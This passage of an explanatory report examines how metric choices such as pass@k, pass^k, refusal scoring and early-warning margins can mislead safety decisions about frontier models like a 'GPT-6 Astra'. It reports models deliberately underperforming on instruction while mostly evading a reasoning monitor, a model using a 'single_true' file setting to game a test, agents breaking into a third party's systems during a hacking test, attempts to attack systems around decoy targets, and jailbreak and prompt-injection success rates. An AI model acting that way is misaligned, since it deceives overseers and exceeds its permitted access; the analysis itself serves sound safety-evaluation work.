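If the slope β stays constant, the formula supports that expectation. The 80% horizon then doubles as fast as the 50% horizon but reaches any given length 2/β doublings later. With a slope of 0.6 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is a year. If a model could do a 16-hour task 50% of the time today, its successors would be able to do it 80% of the time a year from now, provided the slope did not flatten further.

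## Which metric choices mislead safety decisions?

An 80% success rate can be a sensible threshold for an employer deciding when to rely on a model, but it is too late for a developer deciding when to add safeguards. An attacker may need only one success, and waiting for 80% could take a year. A metric that suits one decision can hide a danger or raise a false alarm when used for another.

### How developers state their thresholds

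The leading developers state most of their capability thresholds in words instead of scores. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a "High" capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and a "Critical" one creates a new kind of risk. Severe harm means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Models with High capability need safeguards before release, and those with Critical capability also need them during development. OpenAI applies these levels to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research.

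OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its automated tests. A model that scores above one of these thresholds may have reached a capability threshold, but the score doesn't settle the question. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence, can ask for more thorough studies, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework, notes that the framework gives no details of the tests. OpenAI describes those in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

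Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies even less on scores. One of its thresholds is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic names no test or score that would show this. Instead, it publishes a report every three to six months that presents its evidence and discusses whether its models have crossed a threshold.

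A model reaches Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Whether the pace has doubled depends on the scale used to measure it. If progress is normally equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power each year, Anthropic takes double the pace to mean 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold, which is only 32% faster than ninefold on a logarithmic scale. Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

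Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework pair them with early-warning tests, which are meant to flag any model that could reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

### How refusals change a biology score

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from four tests of whether the model could help a novice create a known biological threat. For three of them, the indicative threshold is roughly the 80th-percentile expert score. For the test of tacit knowledge, which people usually gain only by working in a laboratory, the threshold is the score obtained by choosing the experts' most common answer to each question.

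| Test | What earns credit | Astra's score | Counting refusals as right | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Choosing every true statement and no false one | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | A right written answer | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge | The right option of four | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | A right written answer | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

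Astra passed three of the four thresholds if refusals count as right answers, and two if they don't. On the tacit-knowledge test, its scores correspond to 54 of 60 questions if refusals count as right and 38 if they don't, a difference of 16 refusals. SecureBio, a nonprofit that also tested Astra, leaves refused questions out of the total. That method would give 38 of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold.

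Counting refusals as successes is cautious, because someone who got around the refusals might obtain the answers. But it makes a model that refuses more often look more capable, and a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps on some tests scored this way mostly to safety training, not to new knowledge. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology as a precaution.

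OpenAI used four tests with continuous scores to assess the Critical level in biology. In one, the model predicts how well variants of a virus assemble, and its score is the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements. Astra scored 0.528, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.529 and below the threshold of 0.600. A pass-or-fail result would have hidden both the distance to the threshold and the lack of progress. Astra also scored below the thresholds on the other three tests. OpenAI set those thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts and describes them as preliminary.

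### Why OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical"

A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two criteria. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and write working attacks of all severity levels without human help. The second is that it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI and Irregular gathered evidence with several metrics.

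| Test | Metric | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (known browser flaws) | Combined progress over five attempts, with partial credit | – | 100% |
| SRE-Bench (analysing compiled programs) | Solved in at least one of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench (mostly unknown flaws) | Targets broken into | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (real software and hardware) | Challenges solved | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
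| CyScenarioBench (long attacks) | Solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| CyScenarioBench (long attacks) | Average success rate | 27% | 59% |
| Well-protected browser and operating system | A working attack under expert supervision | – | Both |

On CyScenarioBench, the number of tasks solved at least once rose by half from Sol to Astra, while the average success rate more than doubled. Sol could already solve most of the tasks some of the time, and much of Astra's improvement was in reliability.

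Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is weaker evidence than it looks, because the flaws may have been in its training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different known flaw and used that to run its own code. A model earns full marks if it runs its own code in any of five attempts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test with 20 flaws disclosed more recently. On that test, Astra again ran its own code much more often than Sol, and it used two previously unknown flaws.

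The attacks on the browser and operating system are the most direct evidence. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, but no hints about where to look. Astra could use up to 64 helper agents, and it broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. That version of the browser turned out to lack some of the usual defences, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra took control of the operating system within 12 hours.

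OpenAI gives no success rate for these attacks. One working attack proves that the model can carry it out, but the definition requires "many" systems and these attacks covered only two. FrontierCyber covers many more, and Astra succeeded on several kinds of target there, including browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. The Critical rating is therefore an expert judgement based on all the evidence, rather than the result of one score passing a threshold. AISI's later tests on a simulated company network support the rating.

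OpenAI began to act before it reached that judgement. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra. That standard is much easier to meet than proof that a model has them, and meeting it led OpenAI to monitor all use of Astra with tools. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September and released the model two days later.

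### How many attempts would an attacker make?

If a single successful attack is enough to cause harm, a low pass@1, the success rate of one attempt, can be falsely reassuring. Suppose an agent breaks into a network in 1% of attempts. AISI put the cost of a long run on one of its practice networks at about $85, so an attacker with $10,000 could pay for 117 attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 69%, whereas pass@5, the chance of at least one success in five attempts, is 4.9%.

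That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences. If each failure has a probability d of alerting the defenders and ending the attack, the chance of eventually succeeding is

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

where p is the success rate of one attempt. For p = 1% and d = 10%, this is 9%, however much money the attacker has. For d = 1%, it is 50%. Testers should therefore choose the number of attempts from the threat they have in mind, instead of using four or five because a benchmark does.

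Repeated attempts also help only if the attacker can recognise a success. Someone running an attack program usually sees at once whether it worked. A novice with ten suggestions for repairing a failed experiment may not know which one is right, and trying each could take weeks. The average accuracy of a single answer better reflects the novice's situation, so it makes sense for the biology and hacking tests to use different metrics.

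### When a safeguard must work every time

Pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, overstates how reliable a safeguard is. A filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests is almost certain to block at least one of ten, but has only a 35% chance of blocking all ten. The relevant metric for a safeguard is pass^k, the chance of success on all k attempts.

OpenAI uses a measure of this kind in one of its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The attackers adapt during a conversation, and for a budget of n attacks, the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help. Some other results in the system card are averages. For example, Astra resisted an average of 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, up from 96.23%. In these attacks, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The table shows what these rates,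 and the refusal rates from a set of hacking jailbreaks, would mean for repeated independent attacks.

| Average success of the defence | All 10 attacks fail | All 100 fail | All 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% (Sol, hacking jailbreaks) | 0.5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 91.5% (Astra, hacking jailbreaks) | 41% | 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 96.23% (earlier rate, prompt injection) | 68% | 2% | almost 0 |
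| 99.79% (Astra, prompt injection) | 98% | 81% | 12% |

The improvement against prompt injection is only 3.6 percentage points, but attacks now succeed one eighteenth as often. Even so, a defence that stops 99.79% of attacks would probably fail at least once in a thousand attacks. These figures don't predict how often real attacks succeed, because OpenAI made the jailbreak prompts difficult and adds other safeguards, such as filters, when it releases a model.

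Real attacks aren't independent. An average score of 99.79% could mean that every attack works 0.21% of the time, or that 0.21% of attacks always work. In the second case, anyone who finds one of those attacks can keep using it. A worst-case score would reveal this only if the testers tried one of those attacks.

A test record with no failures can also mislead safety decisions. In tests with decoy targets, Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a note to its system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

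### Early warning

A developer who waits for a model to complete a whole attack before building safeguards may start too late. Suppose an attack has ten stages, and three successive models get past each stage 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. On average they complete 1.5, 2.8 and 5.9 stages, but they finish the attack in 0.6%, 5.6% and 35% of runs. If testers run each model ten times, they will probably first see a completed attack from the third model. If safeguards take one model generation to build, the developer has to start at the second model, which averages 2.8 stages, to have them ready for the third. At that point, testers probably won't have seen the attack succeed.

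Tests can also detect a threshold late because they cover the scale of danger unevenly. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, analyse this with a simple model. They place all dangers on one scale, assume that tests never overstate a system's level, and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. Let y be the true level, T the level that testers are watching for, and r the sensitivity of the tests. If r is the same at every level, then

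chance of detecting level T or above = 1 − exp(−r × (y − T))

When a system's level y has only just reached the dangerous level T, y − T is zero, and so is the chance of detection. Testers who look only for T will therefore always find it late. The solution is to set an alert at a lower level. If the alert is m levels below T, the chance that it has gone off by the time the system reaches T is 1 − exp(−r × m), where r is the detection rate per level.

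| Distance of the alert below the dangerous level, m | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive tests (r = 1) | 0% | 63% | 86% | 95% |
| Less sensitive tests (r = 0.25) | 0% | 22% | 39% | 53% |

More sensitive tests allow a narrower margin. A 95% chance of timely warning requires a margin of about 3/r, which is 3 levels for the sensitive tests and 12 for the others. The tests also underestimate the true level by an average of 1/r, or 1 level and 4 levels, respectively. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting effort between tests near the current estimated level and tests for more severe dangers.

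A margin can't guarantee a warning before the threshold if progress comes in large steps. Suppose the dangerous level is 10, the alert is at 7, and a new system goes from level 6 to 10.5 between two rounds of testing. No test could have triggered the alert in time. The alert still helps afterwards, because with r = 1 there is a 97% chance of detecting that the system has reached level 7, but only a 39% chance of detecting that it has reached level 10. The model also leaves out false alarms, which real tests produce, and real dangers may not fit on a single scale.

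The drawback of a margin is that safeguards start before they are necessary. If AI systems gain one level every two months, an alert three levels below the dangerous one could bring in safeguards six months early. Anthropic's original policy included a sixfold buffer, but the company dropped it in 2024, explaining that the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic replaced it with informal estimates of how further training and research would affect a model's abilities. These estimates avoid false precision but make it harder for outsiders to tell whether the margin has shrunk.

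According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a news summary from 1 December, OpenAI proposes using perplexity alongside other tests to judge when models reach agreed thresholds. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it falls from 7.4 to 2.7 when the loss falls from 2 to 1. It could show general progress without the jumps of a pass-or-fail score, but it would not show which dangerous ability a model has gained.

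### Components that suppress harmful answers

Developers may also make safety decisions about parts of a model. A metric that misses negative effects, as probability did for one attention head in GPT-2 small, could lead them to remove a component that prevents harm. Suppose one component adds 3 to the log-odds of a harmful answer and another subtracts 3:

| Components switched on | Log-odds of the harmful answer | Probability |
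|---|---|---|
| Neither | −3.9 | 2% |
| Only the one that promotes it | −0.9 | 29% |
| Only the one that suppresses it | −6.9 | 0.1% |
| Both | −3.9 | 2% |

A researcher who starts with both components switched off and turns on each one separately will see the probability of the harmful answer rise by 27 percentage points with one and fall by 1.9 with the other. If the researcher ignores changes of less than 5 points, the suppressing component will seem unimportant. A developer who then removed that component to save computing power would raise the probability of the harmful answer from 2% to 29%. Log-odds would have shown two equal and opposite effects. Removing each component separately from the complete model would also have revealed the danger, even with probability as the metric.

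### What does a false alarm cost?

Metrics that give credit generously can make a harmless model look dangerous. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options gives a pass@10 of 94%, which is enough to pass a threshold of 80%. Combining partial progress from several attempts can also mislead. ExploitBench has 16 markers of progress for each flaw. If five attempts each reached three markers that no other attempt reached, the combined score would be 15 of 16, or 94%, although each attempt alone scored only 19%. Real attempts overlap more than this, but the combined score can still correspond to an attack that the model has never carried out.

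*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's response to Astra, which included a two-week pause in some training and a longer delay to its largest planned training run. OpenAI also estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. These measures were a response both to Astra's abilities and to an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into a third party's systems while taking a hacking test.

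Safeguards can also block useful work. Security researchers write sample attacks to check whether a flaw is serious. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed only 2.4% of such tasks with its default safeguards, but 92% for users with approved access. SecureBio found a similar trade-off in biology. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of harmless ones, compared with 66.2% and 99% for Sol.

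Missing a real danger could cost far more than unnecessary safeguards. Suppose safeguards cost $200 million and would prevent $200 billion in damage. They would be worth the money if the chance of that damage without them was more than 0.1%. Testing can rarely rule out a chance that small, so this argument could justify the same safeguards for almost any capable model, whatever its scores. But repeated false alarms also do harm. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) warn in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that people may lose trust in overly strict tests, which would be harmful when a real danger appeared.

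### Fixed numbers or expert judgement?

Gekker and colleagues argue that developers should agree on thresholds when they design a test, before they see the results. They want thresholds that are easy to measure, correspond closely to a particular threat, and leave experts in little doubt about whether a model has crossed them. They also recommend testing at levels close to the threshold as well as at it. Their advice comes from experience in the field, and they have not tested it in experiments.

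Most company policies are much less definite. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its policy used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Many also wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or check whether it had kept its promises.

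The grades measure written commitments, not what companies do, and they partly reflect the graders' judgement. Anthropic, which scored highest, has since rewritten its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic now commits to delay only in certain competitive situations, though it says it may pause in others.

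Anthropic avoids fixed tests, arguing that they may miss new risks or set off alarms well below the level of real concern, and that its best tests change too often for its board to approve each one in advance. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this argument. The company retired two older hacking tests because models had come close to the maximum score, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests for the same reason. It has also retired another biology test, in which some early versions of the model worked out from the phrase "single_true" in a file setting that each question had only one right answer.

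A model could also stay below a fixed cut-off by deliberately giving wrong answers. When OpenAI instructed Astra and Sol to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A cut-off of 80% would have missed both models. OpenAI also had a monitor read the models' written reasoning, but it caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate errors when Astra had instructions to avoid detection. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its abilities when told to, but it doesn't show that Astra does so without instructions.

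Expert judgement can take such problems into account, but it also lets a company explain away an inconvenient result. The company that decides whether a threshold has been crossed also loses out from any delay. Fixed numbers offer some protection if they determine when an investigation must begin instead of what it must conclude. OpenAI's indicative thresholds come close to this, although its advisory group can decide whether to investigate further. A stricter rule would require the company to investigate whenever a score crossed the threshold, and to publish an explanation if it then decided that the model was safe. The drawback is that staff would sometimes have to investigate results caused by a flawed test.

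Reporting several metrics makes it harder to choose a convenient one after the test, but someone must still decide how to combine them. Suppose a company uses ten independent tests, and a harmless model has a 5% chance of crossing the threshold on each. If crossing one threshold is enough to require safeguards, there is a 40% chance of a false alarm. If safeguards are required only when a model crosses all ten, the company will miss a dangerous model with an 80% chance of crossing each one 89% of the time. These rules use the same arithmetic as pass@10 and pass^10, and they can make the overall threshold too sensitive or too lax even if every individual test is sound. If the company fixes the rule before testing, it can't choose one based on the scores, but it must justify any later change in public.
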